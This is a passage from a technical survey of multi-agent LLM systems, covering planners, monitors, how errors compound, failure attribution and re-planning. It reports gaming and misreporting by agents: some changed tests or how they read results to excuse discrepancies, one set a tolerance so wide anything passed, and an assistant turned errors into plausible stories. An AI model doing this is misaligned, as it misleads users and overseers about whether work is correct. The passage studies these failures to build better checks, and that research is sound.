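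Anthropic could stop using fresh starts while Cursor still needed them, probably in part because Anthropic's runs lasted hours and Cursor's lasted days or weeks.

### Who may change the plan

| Question | Magentic-One | Cursor's swarm, as described in January | Anthropic's system, with sprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plans? | The Orchestrator | A root planner, and sub-planners for separate parts | The planner, with details agreed by the generator and evaluator |
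| Who checks, and on what evidence? | The Orchestrator, from the workers' reports | A judge, at the end of each cycle | The evaluator, by using the running program |
| Who may change the plan? | The Orchestrator, at each step or after a stall | Planners, as they explore the code and create tasks | The generator and evaluator, within the specification |
| When does the run end? | When the Orchestrator accepts the result or reaches a limit | When the judge decides not to continue | After the final sprint passes |

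Magentic-One can revise its plan fastest, since the agent that detects a stall can also rewrite the plan, but it has the weakest protection against a wrong answer that looks complete. Anthropic's evaluator has much better evidence, but it compares the program with a specification that another agent wrote, and the article describes no way for it to send the specification back to the planner. If the planner misunderstood the user, the contracts and tests would contain the same mistake.

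Cursor's planners can revise more of the work than either of the other systems allows, but they too begin from instructions that they don't question. According to Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents*, the version later offered to customers proposes a plan and waits for the user to approve it, and then several agents check each other's work against that plan. Cursor warns that a slightly wrong assumption early on can lead to a completely wrong result.

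### What the company reports can establish

These reports show that planners and workers can complete large pieces of software with little or no human help during the run. They are much weaker evidence that the hierarchy is why they succeed. Anthropic did not report what a single agent could do with the team's six hours and $200. Cursor's SQLite test held the models and time limit constant, but it compared two swarms that differed in many other ways.

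Anthropic's more recent *Building agents* (October 2026) suggests that many planners are unnecessary. It describes several business deployments where a single agent often did better than a team of subagents, and often at lower cost and with less delay. The single agent loaded written instructions, called skills, when it needed them. One company served its customers with about a dozen specialist agents, which slowed replies and made a consistent style hard to maintain. The article finds that companies too often copy their organisation chart by giving each department its own agent.

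The October article recommends folding planners and routers into the main agent, but finds subagents useful for verification and parallel work. In the March experiment, the planner remained useful, while the evaluator became unnecessary on easier tasks. The kind of work may explain the difference. An agent answering a customer may need little planning, whereas a generator building a large program from a one-sentence prompt has to decide what the program should contain.

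Companies are still releasing products with these structures. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a preview feature of its coding tool Antigravity in which agents split up a task, coordinate through a shared message board and have a verifier check their work. Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Code Projects on 17 September 2026. In Projects, a coordinator divides a goal among separate coding sessions, reviews what they return, and stores shared information such as deadlines and technical decisions.

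*Orchestration Is the Easy Part of an Agent Fleet* (Churchill, 2026) describes months of running a similar system at a small firm, Workloft. Setting up the coordinator and its workers took about a weekend. Keeping the shared memory accurate was much harder, because the memory stores a decision but cannot detect when the decision later changes. If ten workers read the same outdated fact, they all make the same mistake, and a coordinator that relies on that memory has no basis for correcting them.

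## What a monitor can catch and what it misses

What a monitor can catch depends on when it checks the work, what evidence it uses, how independent it is of the worker, and what it is allowed to do about an error.

A monitor can check an agent's work before, during or after execution, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the tradeoffs. Checking a whole plan in advance lets the system reject it before anything irreversible happens, but requires a complete plan. Checking each action just before it runs suits plans that develop along the way, but cannot cover actions the agent has not yet chosen. Checking the trace afterwards helps with audits but comes too late to prevent harm.

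A monitor's evidence can be a model's opinion, such as a judgment that a revenue report is convincing, or the result of a test, such as a program that adds up four quarterly figures and compares the total with the report.

A monitor's independence from the worker is a matter of degree. A worker can check its own output, or a second agent running the same model with different instructions can check it. A monitor is more independent if it runs on a different model or reads the original filings instead of the worker's summary.

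A monitor may advise the worker, reject the work or change the plan. *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking agents' work, counts a check as verification only if the surrounding software enforces the verdict, so advice that the worker can ignore does not qualify.

The designs described so far differ on all four properties:

- In Generative Agents, each agent checks during the work whether to continue or react, using its own perceptions and memories, and may change only its own plan.
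- In MetaGPT, the Engineer runs tests after writing each file, but it also wrote the code, and it may change only the code.
- In AutoAgents, the drafting observers read the plan before work starts, run on the same model as the Planner, and can only advise it.
- In Magentic-One, the Orchestrator judges progress at every turn from the workers' reports, although it wrote the plan itself, and it may replace that plan.
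- In Cursor's January design, a judge with no part in the earlier work looks at the end of each cycle and decides whether work continues.
- In Anthropic's system, a separate evaluator agrees the tests before each sprint, uses the running program afterwards, and may reject the sprint but not rewrite the specification.

### How errors and false alarms add up

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step is wrong 5% of the time, and the errors are independent of each other. These numbers are invented, but the first three formulas follow a model that Dastidar (2026) sets out in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* If *p* is the chance that a step is right and *n* is the number of steps, the chance that every step succeeds is:

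success = pⁿ = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Now add a monitor after every step. It catches a share *c* = 0.6 of the errors, and the worker repairs a share *r* = 0.8 of those:

success = (p + (1 − p) · c · r)ⁿ = 0.974²⁰ ≈ 59%

More than half of the errors still get through, but cutting the error rate per step from 5% to 2.6% makes a large difference over 20 steps.

Real monitors also reject good work. Suppose this one rejects a share *f* = 0.1 of correct steps, and the attempted repair spoils a share *b* = 0.2 of those:

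success = (p · (1 − f · b) + (1 − p) · c · r)ⁿ = 0.955²⁰ ≈ 40%

A 10% false-alarm rate removes most of the monitor's benefit because correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. In every 100 steps, the monitor catches 3 errors and rejects 9.5 correct steps. If it rejected just under 13% of correct steps, the system would do no better than with no monitor.

Suppose instead that there are no false alarms, but the plan itself is wrong a share *w* = 0.15 of the time and nobody may change it:

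success = (1 − w) · (p + (1 − p) · c · r)ⁿ = 0.85 × 0.590 ≈ 50%

Even a monitor that got every faulty step repaired could not raise this figure above 85%, because in the remaining cases the plan itself would be wrong.

Real errors are not independent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that first errors tend to come early in a run and that accuracy on later steps never recovers. If errors cluster in some runs this way, more runs will be error-free than the formula predicts from the same average error rate. Monitors' misses probably cluster too, since a monitor that overlooks one error is likely to overlook others of the same kind.

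Measured catch rates can be much lower than 60%. Dastidar reports that Leni, a commercial AI business analyst, completed 400 spreadsheet tasks. After each edit, ordinary software recalculated the sheet and a small trained model compared the new values with the request. This monitor flagged 8 of 40 faulty sheets and none of the 357 correct ones, and the system repaired 6 of the 8. With those rates at every step, success in the 20-step example would rise only from 36% to 42%.

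Leni scored 11 percentage points higher than its underlying model alone, and the check accounted for 1.5 of those points. Most of the gain came from better instructions and other parts of the system's structure. The company evaluated its own product, but given this result, it has little reason to exaggerate the value of checking.

### Running a test or asking a model

*Recover* (Cornelio and Diab, 2024) compared the two kinds of evidence directly. The study gave a simulated kitchen robot 12 tasks, such as making coffee, and introduced 12 types of failure. The system used logical rules to compare the scene before and after each action. For example, if the robot held a knife before slicing a tomato and nothing afterwards, the system detected that the robot had dropped an object.

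The rules detected every failure, while a language model identified the failure at the right step only about half the time. But the researchers had written the rules for the same failures they introduced, and the simulator supplied correct labels for objects and sounds. A real kitchen would produce failures that no rule covers. Models have also improved greatly since 2024, so the 50% figure is mainly of historical interest.

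Although detection was perfect, the system recovered from about 70% of the failures. It finished 59% of the easy tasks and 33% of the complex ones. Some of its new plans required two arms, even when the instructions specified that the robot had one.

A 2026 study of traces looked at how often agents' own checks go wrong. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, examined 310 runs in which single agents diagnosed faults in cloud computing systems. They labelled each run with MAST, a list of 14 failure types. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, report how often one of these types, incorrect verification, appeared in failed and successful runs:

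| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones more clearly than any other failure type. Some of this gap comes from the label itself, because an agent that checks a wrong diagnosis and then submits it has almost by definition verified incorrectly. Incorrect verification also appeared in up to half of the successful runs, so it does not always lead to failure. Sebin and colleagues recommend moving the check outside the model by requiring the agent to produce evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before it can finish.

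Running a test helps only if the test can reveal the error. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, asked agents to write programs for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. The agents could run their code and test it before submitting. In 249 cases, they submitted a program that then failed the researchers' tests. A panel of language models classified what had gone wrong with the agents' checking, and a case could have several causes:

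| Problem | Share of the 249 cases |
|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant conditions | 73.1% |
| Tests checked only general properties, such as symmetry | 70.3% |
| Tests and program shared an error or unchecked assumption | 28.5% |
| Agent changed the test, or how it read the result, to excuse a discrepancy | 12.0% |
| Agent changed the program after the last test | 6.0% |
| Tests were too lenient to detect meaningful errors | 4.4% |

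Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected test results. Its tests passed, but the program failed four of the researchers' five checks. In another case, GPT-5.6 Luna set a tolerance so wide that even a motionless structure would have passed.

*CLI-Universe* (2026) also finds that shallow checks are common. It used a model to assign one main cause to each failed run on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. In 36% of Claude Opus's failed runs, the main cause was a check too shallow to reveal the failure. In 47% of the GPT model's failed runs, it was a missing or incorrect check.

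A model that judges work can also give too much weight to the worker's own account. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) planted faults in agents' runs, including claims by the agent that did not match the actual state of the system. The paper's verifier, which queries the trace for evidence, scored 0.90 on these mismatches. For two other verifiers, even the versions with access to the trace scored −0.27 and −0.94, which means they flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones.

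Some tests are too narrow to reveal a faulty plan. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a program that checks mathematical identities while a model is still reasoning, taking about 22 to 25 milliseconds per check. The program can show that a line of algebra is wrong, but not that the model is solving the wrong problem. Although the test is exact, it can also raise false alarms by rejecting a line that is true only under the problem's assumptions.

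### Failures that produce no error message

An agent can go wrong and still return a fluent answer, whereas ordinary software often stops with an error code. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) calls such agent errors silent failures. They include choosing an irrelevant tool or agent, repeating the same steps in a loop, and leaving out information the user asked for.

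Some silent failures occur in code that passes every test. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks on programming tasks with security requirements. It found 170 cases in which the code passed its unit tests but did not meet those requirements. A monitor that reruns the same unit tests would approve all 170.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records silent failures in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks kept passing through most incidents. People reading the assistant's output noticed roughly 70% of these failures. In the most dangerous cases, the model turned an error into a plausible story, so the user received what looked like a normal result. This is one researcher's account of one system, and the true number of silent failures is unknown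 because people can only report the ones they notice.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using AI tools to help annotate them. In most runs, the trace already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure. In a third of the runs, the system detected the error, but its response did not remove the faulty information. More monitoring of the same kind would have done little for those runs, because the system had already noticed the problem.

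### Models that judge their own answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and general knowledge. Models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. The researchers measured how much a verifier would help if the system kept generating answers until the verifier accepted one:

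gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging answers from models in other families. A model gained less from checking another model when their answers were more similar. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family.

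Asking the same model to check its answer again adds little, and bias may be only part of the reason. Judging by phrases such as "let me check", Qwen3 models already checked themselves while solving in 96% of their outputs, and DeepSeek models did so in 73%. A second check by the same model may therefore have few errors left to find.

Stronger models show a similar pattern, though less uniformly. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on difficult mathematics. Gemini was worse at rejecting its own wrong answers than those of the other models. Claude judged almost every answer correct, whichever model had written it. All three found errors more easily in answers from Claude, the weakest of the three. As models improve, then, their remaining errors may become harder for any model to spot.

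Dastidar replaced Leni's usual checker with the model that had edited the spreadsheet, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. This was a single run. The usual checker was both a different model and trained for the job, so the test cannot separate the effect of independence from that of training.

Hamdi and colleagues tested a more independent arrangement, in which one agent wrote the finite element program and another wrote tests from the task description. The tester could run the program but not read its source code or the coder's conversation. It kept its tests from one version to the next, sent written feedback, and alone could approve the final program.

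In one run, the coder's first version matched a known solution almost exactly, but the tester found seven failures when it tried other loads and shapes. Four remained after the first correction. Further tests exposed a separate fault, and the third version passed all 27 of the tester's checks and the researchers' own checks.

With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the estimated chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8%. When each model worked alone and answered once without running code, the figures were 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. The study did not test either model alone with the ability to run code, so some of the improvement may come from running and revising the program rather than from the second agent. The testers approved 16 wrong programs in 170 attempts across both role assignments.

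The best worker is not always the best monitor, because writing programs and testing them are different skills. Among models working alone, Fable wrote correct programs most often, at 87.1%, compared with 54.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. But only 49.9% of Fable's tests accepted correct code and rejected faulty code, compared with 74.3% of Luna's.

### What happens when the check comes late

An error can become harder to recognise as it passes from one agent to the next. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of a researcher agent that reports a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst agent calculates a growth rate from the wrong figure, a writer agent describes "significant cost headwinds", and a reviewer agent approves the text because it is consistent. A reader would then have to trace the text back through the earlier steps to find the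 original mistake.

One study planted 346 wrong numbers in the first stage of a four-agent financial pipeline and asked GPT-4o to find them without the source documents. GPT-4o detected 72.0% in the researcher agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report. Part of this drop may occur because later agents sometimes leave out a wrong number, so there is no error left to detect.

A further experiment compared three versions of the pipeline. The checks were ordinary software that compared the numbers with reference values.

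| Outcome | No check | One check at the end | A check at every hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality rating (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to timing, but the checks also differed in what they could do. The hand-over checks sent corrections to the next agent, while the check at the end could only report an error. An end check that could send the report back might have done much better. The experiment does show that a monitor with no way to get errors corrected has almost no effect on the result, even when it has the right answers.

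The earliest of the three hand-over checks caught 75.4% of the errors, compared with 76.9% for all three together. A builder who can include only one check in such a pipeline should probably put it right after the facts come in.

The lower quality rating came mostly from incomplete repairs. In 87 of 266 interventions, the next agent removed an incorrect number without adding the correct one, leaving a gap in the report. The checks raised only one false alarm.

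### The case against separate monitors

Monitors cost money and time. In the *Recover* study, the model-based check ran after every step, and one run in which it kept missing the failure cost more than $5. Hamdi and colleagues' coder and tester cost about $66 for 85 runs. Claude Opus 5 working alone cost about $39 but succeeded less consistently.

Simple programs can do some checks without a large model. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested programs that examine an agent's commands before they run. Checks on a command's syntax, and on whether the program it calls exists, caught half of all errors without any false alarms. A fuller version caught 95.8% of errors but also stopped 7.0% of correct commands. These checks cover only the form of a command, so a valid command that does the wrong job would still run.

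False alarms are a more serious objection, because they can make a system worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict during a run whether an agent would fail. The model would rate a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

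On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, these interventions cut the success rate of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. The two other models tested lost much less, but neither improved. Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with a simple formula. If *F* is the failure rate without a monitor, *R* the share of failing runs that the monitor rescues, and *D* the share of successful runs that it ruins, then:

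change in success = F · R − (1 − F) · D

On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, one agent failed about 89% of the time. A trial on 50 tasks suggested that the monitor would turn 12% of failing runs into successes and 56% of successful runs into failures. At those rates, the monitor helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, so it would hurt an agent that usually succeeds. In the full test, the monitor improved this agent's results by 2.8 points.

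This is good evidence against interrupting an agent with a bare prediction. The warning included only a prediction that failure was likely, with nothing about what was wrong or how to fix it. Hamdi and colleagues' tester named the failing tests and described the discrepancy, which gave the coder information it could use. Vasudev and colleagues also suggest checking finished attempts and choosing the best, since this doesn't interrupt an agent mid-task. Before relying on a monitor, a builder can run a trial of about 50 tasks, as they did, to see whether it helps.

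Agents also handle many errors themselves. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) studied 1,828 multi-agent traces and found 3,044 errors that did not individually decide the outcome. The agent that made the error corrected it or worked around it in about 35% of cases. An orchestrator intervened in 9.8%, and another agent repaired the error in only 1.4%. These figures exclude decisive errors, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

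Even these lesser errors could matter. Failed MetaGPT runs succeeded 46.2 percentage points more often when replayed with one error corrected than when replayed without a correction. For Magentic-One, the difference was 4.9 points, which could be chance. The corrections came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have supplied knowledge that the original agents lacked.

A monitor may miss the same errors as the worker. Results from Lu and colleagues support using a monitor from a different model family, and Cursor found that reviewers with different models and different information caught more problems between them. But changing the model does not help if the monitor receives the same mistaken specification. To catch a mistake in the specification, the monitor needs the user's original request and the authority to reopen the plan.

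## How much of the plan to redo after an error

Once a system has noticed an error, it has to decide how much of its work to do again. Suppose a planner has divided the revenue report into six steps:

1. Look up the first company's revenue.
2. Look up the second company's revenue.
3. Look up the third company's revenue.
4. Add the three figures together.
5. Divide the total by the whole industry's sales to get the companies' combined share.
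6. Write the page.

The second company reports in yen, and the worker on step 2 copies the figure as if it were in dollars. Step 4 adds the three numbers correctly. At step 5 the combined share comes out far above 100%, which is impossible, so the system has evidence of an error. The table lists the system's options in order of how much of the plan they change, starting with the least.

| Response | Steps run again | Does the wrong figure survive? |
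|---|---|---|
| Retry the failed step | 1 (step 5) | Yes |
| Rerun an earlier step and whatever depends on it | 3 (steps 2, 4 and 5) | No, if the system picks step 2 and the new look-up is right |
| Replace the remaining steps | 1 (step 5, in a new form) | Yes, unless the new steps include another look-up |
| Change the team or the division of the task | At least 3 (steps 2, 4 and 5), if the change reaches step 2 | No, if the change fixes the look-up |
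| Start afresh | 5 (steps 1 to 5) | No, if the new look-up is right |

Retrying makes sense when the step itself failed, for example because a page did not load. Here, the worker would divide the same wrong total again on a retry. A worker under pressure to return a plausible share might choose a larger industry figure, which would hide the error.

Replacing the remaining steps changes more of the plan than rerunning steps 2, 4 and 5, but repeats less of the work. Smallville's agents replace the rest of their day this way whenever they react to an interruption. This suits them because what a character does in the afternoon rarely depends on a number from the morning, but it is a poor fit for a calculation, where later steps use earlier results.

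Starting again removes the yen figure but not necessarily the cause of the error, since the same worker with the same instructions could copy the figure again. Adding a currency conversion step, or an agent that can read Japanese accounts, makes a repeat less likely.

### Keeping finished work also keeps its mistakes

Many systems keep every completed step and change only what is left. This saves money and prevents the planner from discarding good work. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) defines this rule unusually precisely. When a step fails, the planner may use seven operations on that step and the ones after it. It can rerun a step, or give it new instructions, new tools or a new agent. It can also add a step, remove one, or change which earlier results a step receives. Completed steps and their outputs stay unchanged.

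A step counts as completed in Kaer if neither its agent nor the surrounding software reports a failure. In the basic design, the orchestrator does not assess the output. Step 2 of the revenue report would therefore count as completed, and the yen figure would stay in the record for the rest of the run.

Kaer can still work around the wrong figure, because the worker on step 5 can report that one of its inputs contradicts evidence it has checked. Kaer's first suggested repair is to insert a step that derives the value again and connect it to the steps that need it. The old figure remains in the record, but no later step uses it.

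The planner still has to insert the right steps. At step 5, the total looks wrong, but Kaer's planner receives the type of failure and not the outputs. It might add a step that sums the three stored figures again, which would produce the same wrong total. To remove the error, it has to insert steps that look up the second company's figure again and then redo the addition.

An error that produces a plausible result is harder to recover from. If the worker had copied euros as dollars, the combined share might have looked reasonable, and no worker would have reported a contradiction. The wrong figure would then have stayed in every later revision of the plan.

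Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks with obstacles that the user's request did not mention, such as a broken program in which fixing each error exposes another. When all the agents were cooperative, Kaer completed 64.3% of attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.7% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Most of these obstacles stop a step or leave it without enough data, so the results provide little evidence about how Kaer handles wrong values that go unnoticed.

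### Matching the repair to the cause

Xu and Tai (2026), in *Meta-Agent*, describe a system that chooses the size of a repair by classifying the error. Its planner divides a task among specialist agents and writes down what each should receive, what it should produce and how to check the result. A verifier applies those checks before any output reaches the next agent. When an output fails, the system assigns the error to one of three levels:

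- A local error arises in an agent that had correct inputs. The same agent tries again with the verifier's feedback.
- An upstream error comes from an earlier agent whose output the failing agent used. The system reruns the earlier agent and then retries the failing one.
- A structural error lies in how the planner divided the task. The system rebuilds the affected part of the plan.

The same symptom can call for different repairs. In one of Xu and Tai's examples, four agents write a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Suppose the finished code also accepts pairs exactly at the threshold. If the agent that analysed the request never noted that the distance must be strictly smaller, the error is upstream and that agent runs again. If it did note this but the agent writing the code ignored the requirement, the error is local and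 only the code needs rewriting.

In the revenue report, the impossible share comes from an error at step 2, two links back. Rerunning only the step just before the failure would repeat the addition with the same wrong figure. The repair has to correct the figure at step 2 and then rerun step 4 with it. A check at step 2 that the currency matched the filing would have removed the need to trace the error back.

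Meta-Agent averaged 82.7 on six sets of coding, mathematics and reading problems, compared with 80.3 for AFlow, another system that designs workflows automatically. Both used GPT-4o-mini. Removing verification from the stage in which Meta-Agent builds its agents lowered its score on one reading test from 82.7 to 75.6, and removing planning lowered it less. These results come from single runs and measure final answers. Xu and Tai expect local retries to fix most failures, but in their main results they do not report how often the system identified the right level or how often its repairs worked.

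### Returning to a larger goal

*Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a single agent explicit rules for moving from small repairs to larger ones. The agent keeps a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and its current goal at the top. Before the agent starts a goal, and again after a failure or an important change, the model checks whether the goal still serves the task and whether the agent can achieve it now. If a prerequisite is missing, the system puts it on top of the stack.

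In one test, the agent had to settle a shared dinner bill through a payment app, and its first request failed because it had not logged in. The system added logging in as a goal, and the agent then completed the payments. An ordinary reason-and-act agent kept sending unauthorised requests and badly formatted login attempts until it ran out of steps.

After two consecutive failures on the same goal, the model diagnoses the cause. It can add a missing prerequisite, or retry if the fault seems temporary, up to eight times per goal. If the goal was a poor way to divide the task, or cannot progress, the system abandons it and returns to the larger parent goal it was meant to serve. The system can return to each parent at most three times.

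The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the harder part of AppWorld. This part has 417 tasks, which involve writing code to operate simulated apps.

| Model | Reason-and-act agent | Full system | Without the checks on goals | Without diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6 | 30.7 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 30.2 | 31.7 | 29.5 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 52.5 | 51.6 |

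The smallest model gained 22 points, while GPT-4o gained only 1.4, or about six tasks. With either mechanism removed, both larger models did worse than they had without a goal stack. Revising a plan without a good account of what went wrong can therefore make a system perform worse overall.

Most repairs were small. The system added a prerequisite in 65% to 94% of these tasks, depending on the model, and returned to a parent goal in 8% to 27%. With Qwen, it used about twice as many tokens per task as the ordinary agent, but over 40% fewer per solved task because it solved many more tasks.

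The stack records which goal each subgoal serves, but not which earlier results each result depends on, so returning to the parent goal may not lead the agent to the source of an error. In the revenue report, the goal for step 2 would have been completed and removed from the stack before step 5 failed. Returning to the parent would let the agent choose new goals, but the yen figure would still be in its history, with nothing to mark it as suspect.

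### Repairs for failures the system already knows about

Writing a repair is much easier when the system already has a report of what went wrong. *FRAMEWORKERS* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system for making videos. A central agent, the Director, keeps an editable list of tasks such as writing the script, designing the storyboard and generating the clips. The researchers disturbed 991 of these plans. In about half, they deleted a task whose output a later task needed. In the rest, a quality check rejected an output of a completed task.

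| Disturbance | Cases | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Missing task | 495 | 494 (99.8%) |
| Rejected output | 496 | 464 (93.5%) |
| Total | 991 | 958 (96.7%) |

A case counted as recovered if the revised task list dealt with the failure and the remaining tasks could run in a valid order, even if no video was finished. For each rejected output, the system received a summary naming the type of failure. The recovery rates therefore measure how well the system plans a repair after another component has found the problem.

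Missing tasks were probably easier to handle because every agent's description lists the inputs it needs, so a gap in the plan can be found without judging quality. A rejected clip requires deciding whether to regenerate or refine it.

FRAMEWORKERS also keeps completed tasks as a permanent record. When the quality check rejects an output, the Director adds a new task to replace or improve it. This works well for rejected outputs, but a bad result that passes the check stays in use, as in Kaer.

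Redoing an output also has no effect when the fault is in the connection between tasks. In a separate test of 204 workflows with placeholder outputs, 66 GPT-4o runs failed because the system could not match earlier outputs to the inputs a later agent needed. Redoing work rescued only 13 runs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 204 workflows finished, five of them after rework.

### Finding the step that went wrong

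Researchers call the search for the responsible step failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the main benchmark for it, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One. The aim is to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, which they define as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

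decisive step = min { *t* : the run fails, but succeeds if step *t* is corrected }

In the revenue report, this is step 2. The error appears at step 5, but steps 4 and 5 did their arithmetic correctly.

People also find this difficult. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, and each was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. For example, when an agent had failed to find a fact online, the experts had to visit the websites to check whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

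The decisive error can be hard to identify because a failed run usually contains several mistakes, many of them harmless. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that language models often pick a conspicuous mistake as the decisive one, such as a formatting error, even though later steps could have corrected it. In one example, a team of agents was trying to correct a line of code in an obscure programming language. At step 8, the web agent returned incomplete definitions, which the orchestrator passed on unchecked at step 9. At step 12, another agent invented an answer from them. The paper treats step 12 as decisive because correcting either earlier step would have reduced the problem without fully solving it.

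That example also shows why attributing the error is not enough to decide how much of the plan to redo. An agent that retries step 12 still has only the incomplete definitions. Unless it can report that it lacks information, the system may need to rerun step 8 as well.

Length is another difficulty. A model has to connect steps that may lie far apart, with other agents' work between them. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, approach this by starting from the final result and following hand-overs, repeated numbers and other shared text backwards. A model then examines the steps this selects, together with a brief overview of the whole run. In November 2026, they compared this method with ten others and found it the most accurate in each of their main tests. With GLM-5.3-Flash examining the steps, the results were:

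| Failed runs | Average length in steps | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed teams | 8.7 | 54.8% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 51.6 | 29.3% |
| LongRCA, a newer benchmark | 156.0 | 23.6% |

Across all of Who&When, the method found the exact step in 46.7% of cases, up from the 14.2% of 2025. But Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each Who&When task, which a system in real use would not have. They withheld the answer for LongRCA, so the low score there reflects both longer runs and less information. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better on the Magentic-One runs, at 32.8%, but no better across all of Who&When, at 46.2%.

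Other methods may do better. *StepFinder* (2026), which was not in that comparison, reports clearly better results than methods that ask a language model to find the error. It uses a language model only to turn each step into numbers, and a separate small model then finds the anomaly.

Even a weak method can save work on a long task. Suppose a targeted repair reruns *k* steps and picks the right source with probability *a*. If it fails, the system starts afresh and reruns all *n* steps. Assuming that either kind of rerun succeeds once it includes the source, the expected number of steps is:

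targeted repair first = *k* + (1 − *a*) · *n*

This is less than *n*, the number of steps needed to start over immediately, whenever *a* is greater than *k*/*n*. In the revenue report, *k* is 3 and *n* is 5, so the system would need to find the source of the error more than 60% of the time. The best method scores below that on short runs. If a 50-step task needed only five steps rerun, the threshold would be 10%.

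The calculation depends on the system detecting failed repairs. If a repair leaves a plausible wrong answer, the system will accept it and never start afresh. Luo and colleagues also note that they have not tested whether better attribution leads to better repairs.

### Does re-planning improve the plan?

A revised plan can work better than the original even if it looks worse. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the user's home store. A model wrote a list of subgoals, carried them out one at a time and checked each result. If a subgoal kept failing, the model judged whether the plan was still usable, then either continued from the last successful subgoal or wrote a new plan from the current page. Each run allowed one round of re-planning.

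The researchers compared the plans with steps that human experts had identified. Some plans were in ordinary English, and others were in PDDL, a formal language in which each step has stated conditions and effects.

| Share of human steps | English, before | English, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched exactly | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Missing from the plan | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |

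Both kinds of plan differed more from the human version after re-planning, but the agents completed more subgoals and more tasks. Aghzal and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since an agent that has already tried a website can write steps that work on it. Resemblance to a human plan is therefore a poor measure of whether re-planning has helped. However, part of the improvement may come from the extra actions, since re-planning also gives the agent another attempt.

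The main results come from GPT-5 nano, a small model that also judged whether the tasks succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest at carrying out subgoals, gained very little from re-planning.

Many of the errors had little to do with the plan. Even with the human plans, GPT-5 nano finished only 36.4% of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and 10.4% of failures involved repeating the same action more than three times. A new list of subgoals will not help an agent that clicks the wrong button, because it needs a better way of reading the page.

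### Actions that a new plan cannot undo

So far, every step in the revenue report has been safe to repeat. Suppose step 4 also emails the total to a client. Rerunning steps 2, 4 and 5 would correct the figure and send a second email, but the client would still have the first. The repair would therefore have to add a step to the original plan, a message explaining which total is correct.

The Verify-Backtrack Loop has this limit too. Returning to a parent goal changes the agent's plan but doesn't undo its actions, so if the agent has paid the wrong person for dinner, the money is gone. The agent plans its next steps from the resulting situation. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a true rollback for actions that can be reversed.

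Kaer's first suggestion for a temporary fault, such as a timeout, is to run the step again. This is harmless for a look-up, but a payment may have gone through even though the request timed out, so an immediate retry could pay twice. The agent should check the account before retrying.

The affected records also have to be made consistent again. Xu and colleagues point out that one assignment can produce a workbook, a report and changes to business records that must all agree. If another step has already copied the old total into a customer database, the database must be corrected as well as the revenue table. A planner can reduce this risk by scheduling emails, payments and database changes after the checks they depend on.

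### Re-planning that never settles

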